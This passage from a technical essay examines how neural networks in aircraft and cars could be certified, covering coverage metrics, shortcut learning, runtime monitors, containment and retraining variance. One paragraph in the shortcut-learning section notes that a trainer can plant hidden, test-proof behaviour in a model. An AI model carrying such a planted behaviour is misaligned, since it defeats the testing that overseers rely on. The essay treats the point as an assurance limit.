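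In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) later combined neuron coverage, most of the DeepGauge measures and the MC/DC variants in one tool, and tried it on image classifiers and on TaxiNet, a network used in autonomy. Measuring coverage is therefore no longer a practical obstacle, but how useful the score is remains an open question.

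### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Ma and colleagues offered early evidence that tests with higher structural coverage may have a better chance of finding defects. They took the 10,000 test images for a digit classifier and added 10,000 adversarial versions. On one network, neuron boundary coverage rose from 9.1% to 16.2% and strong neuron activation coverage from 13.5% to 27.7%. But these scores cannot fall as tests are added, so adding ordinary images might have produced part of the increase. The result also shows only that images known to fool a network tend to activate it in unusual ways, while a tester needs to know whether unusual activity leads to faults.

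*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) gives another explanation for such results. Its preliminary experiments found adversarial examples throughout the finely divided space that these criteria define, while natural images were very sparse there. The faults that earlier researchers had credited to high coverage were therefore more likely found because the search was aimed at adversarial examples. Sun and colleagues used this kind of search, with software that looked for the smallest change to an image that would satisfy each criterion.

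Harel-Canada and colleagues designed an experiment to raise coverage deliberately and see what happened to the quality of the tests:

1. They took eight networks, six that classify images and two that steer a car, and selected sets of 100 images.
2. They altered the images with two standard attack algorithms, adding a term that rewards even activity across the neurons of a layer. A weight on this term controlled how strongly the algorithm pursued coverage.
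3. They produced 2,095 test sets in this way and measured neuron coverage at four thresholds.
4. They correlated coverage with the share of altered images that fooled the network, with how natural the images looked, and with how evenly the network's answers were spread over the possible classes.

They counted a correlation as strong from 0.7 upwards:

| Property of the test set | Strong positive correlations with coverage | Negative correlations |
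|---|---|---|
| Share of images that fooled the network | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness of the images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Evenness of the network's answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The two strong correlations between coverage and fooling the network came from the same network under the same attack, at neighbouring thresholds. Most of the others were weak, whether positive or negative, so the experiment is better evidence that coverage doesn't predict faults than that it prevents testers from finding them. The average success of the attacks fell from 65% to 35% as the weight on coverage rose from 0 to 100,000, but adding almost any second goal would make an attack less successful at its first.

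The results on evenness suggest how pursuing coverage can distort a test set. In a separate experiment, Harel-Canada and colleagues took 30 correctly classified images of each digit and altered them to increase neuron coverage by about 40%. The network then classified 45% of the images as an 8. Images of 8s activate more neurons than other digits do, so the easiest way to raise coverage was to make the images resemble an 8. The researchers also examined images generated by DeepXplore and by DeepTest, the tool for steering networks. They found many driving scenes that had turned completely white but still had the original steering angle as the expected answer.

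Other researchers have come to similar conclusions. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) is one example, though Harel-Canada and colleagues describe the early studies of this kind as preliminary and limited to defect detection.

Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, asked whether coverage helps improve a network. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), they generated test images with DeepHunter, a coverage-driven tool, and retrained networks on them. Coverage went up, but the networks' quality did not rise accordingly. DeepHunter was also less effective than projected gradient descent, a standard attack that ignores coverage.

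In nearly all these experiments, a "fault" is an adversarial example. The results, both positive and negative, therefore don't show whether coverage would help testers find ordinary failures, such as a missed pedestrian in a wheelchair.

### The defence of neuron coverage

Coverage of ordinary code doesn't reliably predict faults either, as supporters of neuron coverage can point out. Harel-Canada and colleagues cite research to that effect and don't claim that neuron coverage is useless. But DO-178C doesn't use structural coverage to predict the number of faults. When a tool reports that no test ran `warn := False`, an engineer can read the line, see that it silences a ground warning, and ask who required it. If the tool reports that no test activated neuron 214, the engineer doesn't know whether the tests include no wheelchairs, the neuron has no effect, or the activity it represents never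 occurs on a road.

Another defence of coverage is that it makes tests more varied, which a count of faults does not measure. Pei and colleagues ran their software three times with coverage as a goal and three times without. With coverage as a goal, the total change in pixel values from the original images was 7% to 30% larger, but the software found 10% to 14% fewer inputs on which networks disagreed. Pei and colleagues accept the lower count because many of the extra disagreements could have the same cause. That is reasonable, but distance in pixels is a poor measure of variety for a safety case, since a white rectangle also differs greatly in pixel values from any street scene.

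Some researchers accept that counting neurons is too crude and try to improve on it. In *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) estimate which components of a network matter most and use them to judge the semantic diversity of a test set. They report that the method is useful and effective on several networks, though part of the evidence again comes from adversarial images.

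Neural Coverage (NLC), introduced in 2023, is one of the strongest recent successors to neuron coverage. It measures how the outputs of a whole layer are distributed instead of whether each neuron is on. In *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) acknowledge NLC's strong experimental results but find that it departs from two basic principles of coverage. Adding a test should never lower the score (monotonicity), and the order of the tests should not affect it.

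Both principles matter for certification. Without monotonicity, a developer could improve a score by deleting an inconvenient test. If the order of the tests affects the score, two laboratories could run identical tests and report different results. Kim and colleagues also question how the original experiments ranked test sets from worse to better. If that ranking is wrong, a measure's agreement with it is weak evidence that the measure tracks test quality.

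*Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still uses the analogy with code, introducing the coverage measures by arguing that neuron activity should determine whether an input has passed through all possible cases. In the six-neuron example, two tests give 100% neuron coverage but exercise only two on/off patterns.

Coverage might still help testers choose which images to examine first, since an image that pushes many neurons outside their training range could be worth checking. The evidence for this use is mixed. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) reports that ordering tests by existing coverage criteria was neither effective nor efficient, although it also proposes a competing method.

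### What coverage of data and conditions can replace

Developers can also measure how much of the ODD their tests cover, as in the DLR studies of collision avoidance. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl point out in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* that measures based on a network's structure are burdensome when developers retrain repeatedly. They argue that testing gives more assurance when developers combine these measures with ones that don't depend on the implementation.

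ODD coverage can do some of what structural coverage does for ordinary software. It shows which test data are missing and, if developers and regulators agree on the bins, gives them a stopping point for testing. The bins stay the same after retraining, so the developer can keep the same test plan but has to rerun every test.

But ODD coverage can't replace the check for behaviour that the requirements don't specify. Its bins come from conditions engineers wrote down, so it corresponds to DO-178C's check that the tests cover the requirements, not to the separate check that the tests exercise the code.

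The developer of a pedestrian detector can therefore report 100% MC/DC on the inference code and 100% coverage of the ODD's bins. Neither figure would show how the network responds to an untested combination of clothing and background.

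## Can unintended behaviour be ruled out?

Developers can rule out unintended behaviour only if they can check a network's output against a correct answer for every permitted input. They can't do this for a pedestrian detector, so they can at best limit the harm that unexpected outputs cause. The cockpit warning wrongly stayed silent because of an extra branch, which a coverage tool could flag and a programmer could delete. A network computes its wrong answers with the same weights and code as its right ones, so it has no separate faulty part to find and delete.

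### Four definitions and one faulty detector

Suppose the training images come from city centres, where nearly all the pedestrians in the road are on zebra crossings. The trained detector responds to the stripes more than to the people. On an ordinary street in daylight, it misses a man who steps out between two parked cars. Further on, it reports a person on an empty crossing. Whether these errors count as unintended behaviour depends on the definition:

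| Definition | The man it missed | The person who wasn't there |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C and ISO 26262: behaviour that no requirement asks for | No, because missing him violates HLR-20 | Yes, because HLR-20 doesn't mention false detections |
| FAA: the output for an input outside the ODD | No, because the street is inside the ODD | No, for the same reason |
| Innocuity: unacceptable effects of a part that the intended behaviour doesn't need | Only if someone can identify such a part | Only if someone can identify such a part |

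Under DO-178C, as quoted in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), verification should provide "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality". Part 6 of ISO 26262 uses the same phrase for software unit testing. Both standards call for confidence rather than proof. Neither helps with a detector that relies on stripes but has so far given the right answers, because its behaviour still matches the requirement.

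The FAA's definition, which Bezzecchi and colleagues report, is the easiest to apply if instruments can measure the ODD's limits. But under this definition, every output inside the ODD counts as intended, including both of these errors. The FAA would have to catch them through its other characteristics, such as the model's expected error.

Innocuity belongs to the Overarching Properties, a framework that a working group developed with NASA and the FAA so that applicants could propose new ways of showing compliance. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) lists its three properties:

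- **Intent:** the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to what people want.
- **Correctness:** the implementation is correct with respect to the defined behaviour, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the implementation that the defined behaviour doesn't require "has no unacceptable impact".

Innocuity permits extra behaviour as long as it is harmless, which is more realistic for a network than permitting none. However, nobody can identify the part of the detector that the intended behaviour doesn't require, because the weights that respond to stripes also help it find people on real crossings. Missing the man still violates correctness, so the framework as a whole would cover that error.

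### Shortcut learning

A network learns a shortcut when it solves its training task using something that happens to accompany the right answer. AI Futures' *An AI System Does Not Always Do as We Intended* describes an example from a 2019 study by Winkler and colleagues, in which a commercial skin-cancer classifier was heavily influenced by the purple marks that doctors draw near suspicious moles. The marks reflect a doctor's opinion, so the classifier was partly repeating that opinion.

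Test scores can hide a shortcut if the test images contain the same correlation that the network learned to rely on. Suppose 99% of the labelled pedestrians are on crossings, and the detector finds 99.9% of those but only half of the others. Its overall recall is 99.4%. On roads where half the pedestrians cross elsewhere, the same detector would find only 75%.

A dishonest trainer can also plant a behaviour that no feasible amount of testing will reveal. Cryptographers have proved this under standard assumptions about which calculations are infeasible. For some kinds of model, reading the weights doesn't reveal the behaviour either. This rules out a general test that could examine any finished network and certify that nothing is hidden in it. The result concerns sabotage, so it doesn't mean that accidental shortcuts are undetectable.

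### Looking at what the network relies on

Explanation tools try to show which features of the input determine a network's output. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, applied one to a network that locates the four corners of a runway. The images came from two simulators and two satellite-image sources. The network divides each image into 256 patches and represents each patch as 384 numbers. The analysis had three steps:

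1. An algorithm rewrote each patch's numbers as a combination of at most 8 patterns from a dictionary of 512.
2. The researchers measured how often each pattern occurred in each of the four image sources. They labelled the half whose frequency varied least "content" and the other half "style", because a runway keeps its shape in every source while colours and textures change.
3. They scored the network's reliance on each pattern by multiplying its average strength over all patches by the weight that the final layer gives it.

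Content patterns accounted for 82% of the total reliance and style patterns for 18%. In the examples shown, content patterns responded to runway markings, tarmac edges and the horizon. A reviewer can look at such pictures and judge whether they make sense, but can't do the same with raw weights.

The 82% is weaker evidence than it looks. A second network, trained without a pretrained model, scored 80%, although its average error on test images was 7.4 pixels, compared with 4.4 for the first. The score therefore didn't distinguish the better network from the worse one. The score also rises with how often a pattern occurs. If patterns that occur evenly in all four sources also tend to be common, part of the 82% would appear regardless of what the network had learned. Valentin and colleagues leave to future work the more direct test of removing a pattern and seeing whether the output changes.

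The tool also can't recognise a shortcut that all the image sources share, such as clear skies. This is the problem with the faulty pedestrian detector. If people stand on zebra crossings in every image source, the stripes count as content, and the detector gets an excellent score for relying on them.

### Searching for failures and proving their absence

Engineers can also search directly for inputs that make a network fail. *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns* focuses on inputs that a classifier gets wrong with high confidence, because low confidence at least gives a warning. It argues that a search should value the set of mistakes as a whole, because valuing each mistake separately, as earlier work did, gives an incomplete picture of a classifier's limits. For example, an engineer learns little more from fifty missed pedestrians with the same cause than from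 one.

Searches do find failures. DeepTest, for example, produced thousands of violations in three steering networks. An engineer could expose the faulty detector's shortcut within minutes by erasing the crossing from a photograph and checking whether the detected person disappears, but only if someone had thought of crossings. A search that finds nothing doesn't even give a statistical bound, because the 3/n rule requires tests that resemble real operation, and searches are designed to use unusual ones.

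A proof over a region of inputs can show that a certain kind of failure is absent there. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reports that the solver Reluplex proved ten properties of early collision-avoidance networks. But somebody first has to state the property in terms of the network's inputs, and nobody can define in pixels the set of all streets without a crossing. On the properties that can be proved for images, such as local robustness, the faulty detector could even do better than a sound one. Its answers may be very stable, because changing every pixel by one step of brightness leaves the stripes visible.

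*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describes the most complete method for detecting unintended behaviour before deployment. It compares collision-avoidance networks with a reference table at every point of a discretised input space. In the best designs, the networks gave the right output for at least 97% of the points, and a lookup table supplied the answers for the rest. The comparison finds every wrong output on the grid, whatever caused it. It doesn't check inputs between the grid points, and it needs a reference table, which a pedestrian detector doesn't have.

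For networks without a reference table, the DLR researchers cite a 2024 paper by Henry Späth and Zamira Daw on detecting unintended behaviour in machine learning. Daw's institute is developing a measure called behavioural coverage, meant to show how thoroughly tests have explored a network's decisions. The University of Stuttgart's *CoVernet* page describes the project's aims but gives no results.

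### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

If developers can't find every failure in advance, they can try to detect risky inputs while the system runs. One common design uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then reconstructs it. It tends to reconstruct unfamiliar inputs much less accurately than inputs like those in its training data. Luettig and colleagues use one in a system that identifies lights plugged into an aircraft's electronics by their voltage at different currents. Mistaking another device for a light could start a fire, so the system rejects any device whose voltage curve the autoencoder reconstructs badly.

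Valentin and colleagues used their dictionary of patterns to build a different kind of monitor. It checks whether the image contains the features the network needs, and the system discards the output if they are missing. The monitor used only 34 of the 512 patterns. The researchers tested it on landing images cropped so that the runway was either in view or had all four corners outside the frame.

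The monitor achieved an AUROC of 0.96, meaning it ranked a random image with a runway above a random image without one 96% of the time. This figure may overstate how well the monitor would work in service. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly rejected 1% of the good images would let through about 44% of the bad ones. The test was also fairly easy, since a missing runway is a much larger change than an unusual one. About 7 of the 34 patterns were style patterns, so the monitor relied partly on the look of the images.

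A monitor like this could make the zebra-crossing problem worse. It checks for the features that the detector uses, so if those are stripes, it will accept a phantom pedestrian on an empty crossing.

Some failures occur on familiar inputs. *Detection of unknown unknowns in autonomous systems* describes failures that come from a change in how a system behaves while its data keep their usual distribution. Monitors that check for a shift in the data are poorly suited to detecting these failures, and would also miss the unusually warm air that causes the take-off network to err in Kaakai and colleagues' example.

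### Containing the network

Engineers can leave the network as it is and limit what its output can do. Darren Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace took this approach with a network that uses camera images to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centre line. Conventional software surrounds the network:

1. Three monitors estimate the same distance from satellite navigation, from a conventional image-processing algorithm, and from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration.
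2. A selector chooses the monitor with the highest confidence.
3. A contingency manager uses that estimate to predict where the aircraft would stop, and then lets it continue, slows it down or halts it.

The team deliberately trained the network badly. In one case they trained it only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and in another they trained it on afternoon images and ran it at noon. Both times the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The slides present these as demonstrations and don't give the number of trials, so they show that the design can work but not how often it would fail.

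The monitors are also less independent than they look. The satellite estimate can take a corrected position from the image-processing monitor, and the inertial estimate starts from one of the other two. A painted line that the image-processing algorithm misread could therefore cause errors in all three.

Cofer describes the result as having no unintended functionality, because unexpected behaviour in the network doesn't affect the aircraft's safety. This stretches DO-178C's definition, since the network may still do things that no requirement asks for. The result is much closer to innocuity. In *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, Cofer reports a later flight demonstration of the same idea around a collision-avoidance network and again refers to guaranteeing the absence of unintended behaviour. The flight can't provide that guarantee, which has to come from verifying the monitors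 and the switching logic.

Cofer asks whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. They can for taxiing, because several instruments measure the aircraft's position and stopping is usually safe. But an aircraft that stops on a runway creates a new hazard, so the team added the option of slowing down.

The pedestrian detector is harder to contain. A laser scanner could have spotted the man between the parked cars, and braking whenever either the scanner or the network reported something would have protected him. But the car would then also brake for the phantom on the crossing. If it braked only when both agreed, it would ignore the phantom, but the man would be in danger again. A check that could settle the disagreement would have to recognise people, so it would need much the same verification as the network. *Safety Assurance for Artificial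 Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran until 2024, still calls for more research on real-time monitoring.

### Which claim can a developer support?

To claim that unintended behaviour is absent, a developer needs a correct answer for every input the system accepts, as with the collision-avoidance tables. A developer can also claim that one particular failure is absent from the region a proof covers. No method supports either claim for pedestrian detection as a whole.

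Testing can bound the likelihood of unintended behaviour where failures have minor effects and the test conditions match real use. The bound covers only the kinds of input in the sample, so 3,000 successful tests on zebra crossings do not bound the likelihood of failure when a man is between parked cars.

**Containment** is the strongest claim available for most networks, provided that a simple check and a safe fallback exist. Its main advantage is that it brings back a requirement that engineers can write down. An invented one for the taxiing aircraft might read:

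- **MR-5.** The monitor shall command a halt when the predicted stopping point is more than 8 metres from the centre line.

This can be refined into code, traced and tested like the cockpit warning, and it doesn't depend on why the network went wrong. The claim is then only as reliable as the position estimate, the braking model and the assumption that stopping is safe.

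## Does it matter that retraining gives a different network?

It matters when a developer retrains a network after approval, because tests of the old network don't show how the new one behaves. It matters much less that nobody can repeat the original training run exactly, since the aircraft or car runs the frozen weights and never the training program. Arguments about "non-deterministic" neural networks often run together three kinds of variation:

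| What varies | Example | Can engineers remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The outputs of one frozen network | A language model picks each next word partly by chance | Yes, by leaving out the random draw |
| The result of repeating one training run | The same program and the same images produce different weights | Often, at a cost |
| Networks that score equally well | Two detectors each find 99.9% of pedestrians but miss different people | No, because the training data fit both |

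In *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, a paper on rules for AI systems, Zietsman (2026) argues that DO-178C's traceability fails for neural networks partly because a fixed model can give different outputs for identical inputs. That is normal for chatbots but not for a pedestrian detector with frozen weights.

Making training repeatable would not remove the variation in the last row. The program would produce the same detector every time, but the images would be just as consistent with other detectors it never produced.

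### Why training runs don't repeat

Training usually starts from random weights, shows the network the images in a random order, and randomly flips or crops them. These random choices come from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed, so an engineer can repeat them by fixing the seed.

Rounding is harder to control. A computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different sums for 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100 + 0.4 is 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

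Now suppose a neuron outputs max(0, total − 100). Its output is 0 with one order of addition and 1 with the other. Training software does not adjust the neuron's weights for an example when the output is 0, but it does when the output is 1. After one example, the two runs have different weights, and every later correction starts from those weights.

Real training software typically keeps about seven significant digits, so the first difference is far smaller. But a graphics processor adds numbers in many parallel threads, and the order of addition depends on which thread finishes first. *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (Pham, Qian and colleagues, 2020) describes two further causes. Parallel loading can change the order of the images even when the seed is fixed, and some libraries time several algorithms at the start of a run and use the fastest, which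 can differ between runs.

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, showed that a minute change to one weight can change the result of training. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, with every source of variation switched off. They then repeated the run after changing one weight by the smallest amount the number format allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After one pass through the training images, the two networks scored 25.74% and 25.56% on the test images. After three passes they scored 41.27% and 30.85%. By the end both scored about 90%, only 0.12 points apart.

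The similar final scores hide different networks. Summers and Dinneen also trained 100 networks for each source of variation, holding the others fixed, and counted how often two networks gave different answers to the same image:

| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy | Images on which two networks disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 points | 10.7% |
| Order of the training images | 0.25 points | 10.6% |
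| Random alterations of the images | 0.23 points | 10.7% |
| Low-level computing library | 0.22 points | 10.5% |
| All of the above | 0.26 points | 10.7% |
| One bit of one weight | 0.21 points | 10.6% |

The size of the initial difference hardly matters, because training amplifies any difference to about the same level. Fixing the seed without controlling the rounding therefore does almost nothing to make retraining reproducible.

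### How different are the networks?

Pham and colleagues trained an image classifier 16 times with the same seeds, data, software and type of graphics card. Overall accuracy ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%, but accuracy on pictures of camels ranged from 38.1% (8 of 21 test images) to 90.5% (19 of 21). The camel result is the most extreme from 66 such sets of runs, so it isn't typical. They point out that similar variation in how well a car recognizes pedestrians could endanger people even if overall accuracy barely changed.

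Without fixed seeds, one small digit classifier failed to learn in 4 of 16 runs, scoring below 20%, while the best run reached 99.0%. Any developer would notice that failure and start again, but smaller differences are easier to overlook. Pham and colleagues surveyed 901 researchers and practitioners, and 83.8% were unaware or unsure that software and hardware alone could cause such differences.

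Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet in *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (2022). The standard deviation of accuracy between runs was at most 0.10 percentage points, but two networks disagreed on about 15% of the images. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of the least stable class varied 23 times as much as overall accuracy.

Some of that factor of 23 comes from the small size of the classes. CIFAR-100 has 10,000 test images but only 100 per class. If errors varied independently from image to image, a typical class's accuracy would vary about √100 = 10 times as much as overall accuracy. The least stable of the 100 classes will vary much more than the typical one.

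Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, makes the strongest case that the differences don't matter. He trained the same CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times, changing only the seed. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. He then split the test images in half and found that the quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second.

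Most of the spread was therefore luck with particular test images. Jordan estimates that on an unlimited supply of similar images, the standard deviation across training runs would be only 0.033 points. So if a safety claim concerns average accuracy in conditions like those of the training data, one training run is about as good as another.

The claim about a single image is much less stable. Of Jordan's 60,000 networks, 36.2% gave the right answer for one test image and 60.7% for another. The seed could likewise affect whether the approved network recognises a particular person at the roadside.

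These measurements date from before 2025, and most come from networks that classify small images. Researchers are still studying the question. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026), for example, compares performance distributions across network designs and tasks.

### The cost of repeatable training

Summers and Dinneen report that switching off the random behaviour of one widely used library slows it by about 15%. Zhuang and colleagues found that, on one graphics processor, deterministic training took 1% longer for MobileNet, a compact network, and 85% longer for VGG-19, a larger one.

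In the worst case, training a small test network with large filters on an older processor took about seven and a half times as long as normal. The study calls this a 746% "overhead", but its chart takes normal training as 100%, so the figure is the total relative time. The processors are designs from 2016 to 2018, and the slowdown fell sharply from the oldest to the newer ones, so the figures may overstate the slowdown on current hardware.

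Google's TPU chips, which compute in a fixed order, showed no variation in accuracy once the seeds were fixed. But they still round numbers, so their results can depend on the order of the inputs. When Zhuang and colleagues gave a TPU all 50,000 training images in a single batch, shuffling the images changed the trained networks' predictions, even though the order should make no mathematical difference.

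Running everything on a single processor thread would also make training repeatable, but Pham and colleagues warn that many models would then take months or years to train. *Synthesizing Irreproducibility in Deep Networks* (2021) calls variation unavoidable in large systems that spread training over many machines.

### What certification needs

A developer may not need repeatable training for approval. DO-178C requires developers to keep what they need to regenerate the software. An engineer who has to reissue it in ten years can compile the archived inference code and weights file with the same compiler and get the same executable without retraining the network. The standard has never required a programmer who implements the same requirement twice to write the same code.

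European guidance follows similar reasoning. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA separates training from inference and focuses on the static model installed in the aircraft. Developers must identify the hardware and software they used for training. Under objective LM-03, they must qualify that environment only if they claim certification credit for it, for example by arguing that the training process reliably produces a safe model.

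On this view, training that can't be repeated exactly causes trouble only when the developer claims credit for the training process or retrains the network after approval.

A developer who archived the images, training code and seeds, but not the weights, could not rebuild the approved software. Pham and colleagues trained 16 networks with all of those held fixed, and the networks still differed. This doesn't refute the argument, because weights take the place of source code in any sensible scheme, and developers must archive source code anyway.

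A developer might find that 20 networks trained with the same recipe all meet the requirements, and ask to skip the tests for the twenty-first. That request relies on a claim about every network the recipe could produce. By the same reasoning as for failure-free tests, 20 successes show with 95% confidence only that fewer than 14% of training runs would produce a network that fails the requirements.

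The claim would also take a lot of work to maintain, because machine-learning libraries change often. Zietsman writes that DO-330, the aviation standard for qualifying tools, lets a developer reuse an unchanged tool in an unchanged environment. If only the environment changes, the applicant has to show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool changes, the applicant must requalify the parts that an impact analysis identifies.

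The argument overlooks repeated attempts at the test. Jordan's networks averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. If the pass mark is 94.6% and scores follow a bell curve, about one run in nine passes by luck. A developer who trains 20 networks has a 91% chance of getting at least one pass, and Jordan's results imply that the winner is hardly better than the rest. The pass is close to worthless, even though the developer has claimed no credit for the training process and hasn't retrained after approval.

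A developer could keep retraining until a network passes the test by luck. An auditor can prevent this by asking how many networks the developer trained, and by requiring the final test to use images that nobody has used to compare candidate networks. Developers of ordinary software can't cheat as easily, because recompiling a program that failed a test doesn't give it another chance of passing.

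Retraining can help engineers find the cause of a failure. If they suspect that a group of badly labelled images caused a detector to miss a pedestrian, they can remove the images, retrain, and check whether the detector now finds the person. But a new run could change the result even with the same images. To separate the effect of the labels from chance, the engineers would have to train several networks with the suspect images and several without, and compare the two groups. The two-situation argument doesn't cover this case either, because the engineers may never install any of these networks.

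### Underspecification

Many different networks can be trained on the same data and score equally well on the test data but behave differently elsewhere. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification in 2020. Zhuang and colleagues cite that work among the studies showing that models with similar overall scores can perform unacceptably on parts of the data.

Jordan's experiments put figures on the effect. He trained 1,000 ImageNet classifiers that differed only in their seeds and estimated how much their accuracy would vary on three kinds of image:

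| Kind of image | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|
| Photographs like those in the training set | 0.034 points |
| ImageNet-V2, photographs that other researchers collected to match | 0.071 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch, which shows the classes as sketches | 0.257 points |

The runs performed almost equally well on the familiar task, but their spread was more than seven times as large on the sketches. Among 50 such networks, one would expect some pair to differ by over a point on the sketches. Jordan found similar increases on two other sets of unfamiliar images and writes that nobody knows why they occur. A point is a modest difference, so this experiment supports a milder conclusion than the word "diverge" suggests. It also compares only averages, and two networks with equal averages can fail on different images.

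Language models gave a larger spread. Jordan took two versions of BERT, a network that another group had already trained on text, and trained each further to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Each version had 1,000 separate runs, all starting from the same downloaded weights. The estimated standard deviation was 0.21 points for the smaller version and 2.08 for the larger. A developer who updates a detector by continuing to train from its approved weights therefore can't assume that the result will stay close to the original.

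The pedestrian detector that relies on zebra crossings scored 99.4% on its test set but missed half the people who crossed elsewhere. If training with another seed produced a network that found 90% of those people and was otherwise the same, it would score 99.8% on that test set. On roads where half the pedestrians cross elsewhere, it would find 95% of all pedestrians, while the first network would find 75%.

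### Predictive multiplicity

Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun introduced a way to measure such differences in 2020, under the name predictive multiplicity. It starts with the set of all models whose loss (their error on the data) is within a tolerance ε of the best achievable loss. One model from the set serves as the baseline. Two numbers then describe how much the others differ from it:

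- **Ambiguity** is the share of inputs on which at least one model in the set disagrees with the baseline.
- **Discrepancy** is the largest share of inputs on which any single model in the set disagrees with the baseline.

Take ten images, five networks that answer "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", and a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Network A is the baseline:

| Network | Images it gets wrong | Error rate | Images on which it disagrees with A |
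|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10% | – |
| B | 3 | 10% | 3, 10 |
| C | 5, 10 | 20% | 5 |
| D | 1, 2 | 20% | 1, 2, 10 |
| E | 4, 6, 7 | 30% | Outside the set |

If no other model does better than A and B, the best error rate is 10%, so the set contains every network with an error rate of up to 20%, which excludes network E. At least one of the remaining networks disagrees with A on each of images 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10, so the ambiguity is 50%. Network D disagrees with A on three images, more than any other network does, so the discrepancy is 30%.

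Replacing A with D lowers the score from nine correct images to eight. D misses two people whom A found and finds one whom A missed. Both networks meet a pass mark of 80%.

When networks have millions of weights, nobody can list all the ones that come within ε of the best. A developer who trains and compares 20 of them learns only that the true ambiguity and discrepancy are at least as large as the values for those 20.

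High accuracy limits how much the original and retrained networks can disagree on the test data. Two detectors that each find 99,900 of the same 100,000 labelled pedestrians can disagree on at most 200 of them. However, those are the people a safety assessor cares about, and the limit doesn't apply to people unlike those in the test set. Even if the assessor examined all 100 of the approved detector's misses and found each one tolerable, a retrained detector could meet the same 99.9% requirement with 100 different misses.

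### Evidence after retraining

When a programmer changes one line of the cockpit warning, the trace limits what the team must retest. Adding 200 images of wheelchairs at dusk sets no such limit, because retraining on them can change any weight. Salay and colleagues noted in 2017 that retraining can produce networks that are very different in structure even if they behave similarly, which makes it hard to reuse parts of earlier safety assessments.

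What a developer can reuse depends on what the evidence was about:

| Evidence | Still valid for the retrained network? |
|---|---|
| Tests of the inference code | Yes, if the layers and the limits on the weights are the same |
| Checks of the training data against requirements such as DR-4 | Yes for the old images, but the added ones need checking |
| Accuracy on the test set | No, the developer has to run the test again |
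| Review of each missed pedestrian | No, because the misses may be different people |
| Proofs of local robustness | No, because a proof uses the weights |
| A monitor that reads patterns inside the network | No, because the patterns may have changed |
| A monitor that measures position independently | Yes, if it never assumed anything about the network's errors |

Most of the repeated work is computation, which a developer with an automated test suite can redo overnight. People still have to review the misses and, if misses from the old test set guided the retraining, collect new test images.

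Regulators currently avoid much of the problem by approving networks that don't change. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA will approve "learned" systems, whose models stay fixed after deployment, before "learning" ones that adapt in service. EASA is similarly cautious about changes to the hardware or software on which a network runs. The earlier certification doesn't carry over automatically, and an impact analysis is needed to determine which objectives to reassess.

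### Remedies

Deterministic training makes a run repeatable, which helps an engineer trace a bug or an auditor confirm where a network came from. It does little to make a retrained network behave like the one it replaces, because the purpose of retraining is usually to change the data. Changing a single bit, a much smaller change than adding 200 photographs, was enough to make two otherwise identical runs disagree on a tenth of the images.

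**More stable training** reduces the spread between runs. When Zhuang and colleagues added batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network, to a small classifier, the standard deviation of its accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.30 points. Jordan found that leaving out the random alterations of the images produced 3.5 times as much variance as leaving out 80% of the images, though both changes lowered average accuracy to 87.5%. The alterations therefore help to stabilise training. Both results concern average accuracy, which is the most stable property of a retrained network.

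**Averaging several networks** can also reduce the variation in individual answers. When Summers and Dinneen combined two of their networks, accuracy rose by 1.8 points on average, because the two made different mistakes. Most of the many methods they tried for reducing the variation had no apparent effect, but they recommend two that add no training time. One trains and combines several networks in the time a single network normally takes to train, and the other averages a network's answers over altered copies of the same image. Both require more computing for each image, which is a drawback in a car or aircraft. The combined network is also still only one of many that would fit the data.

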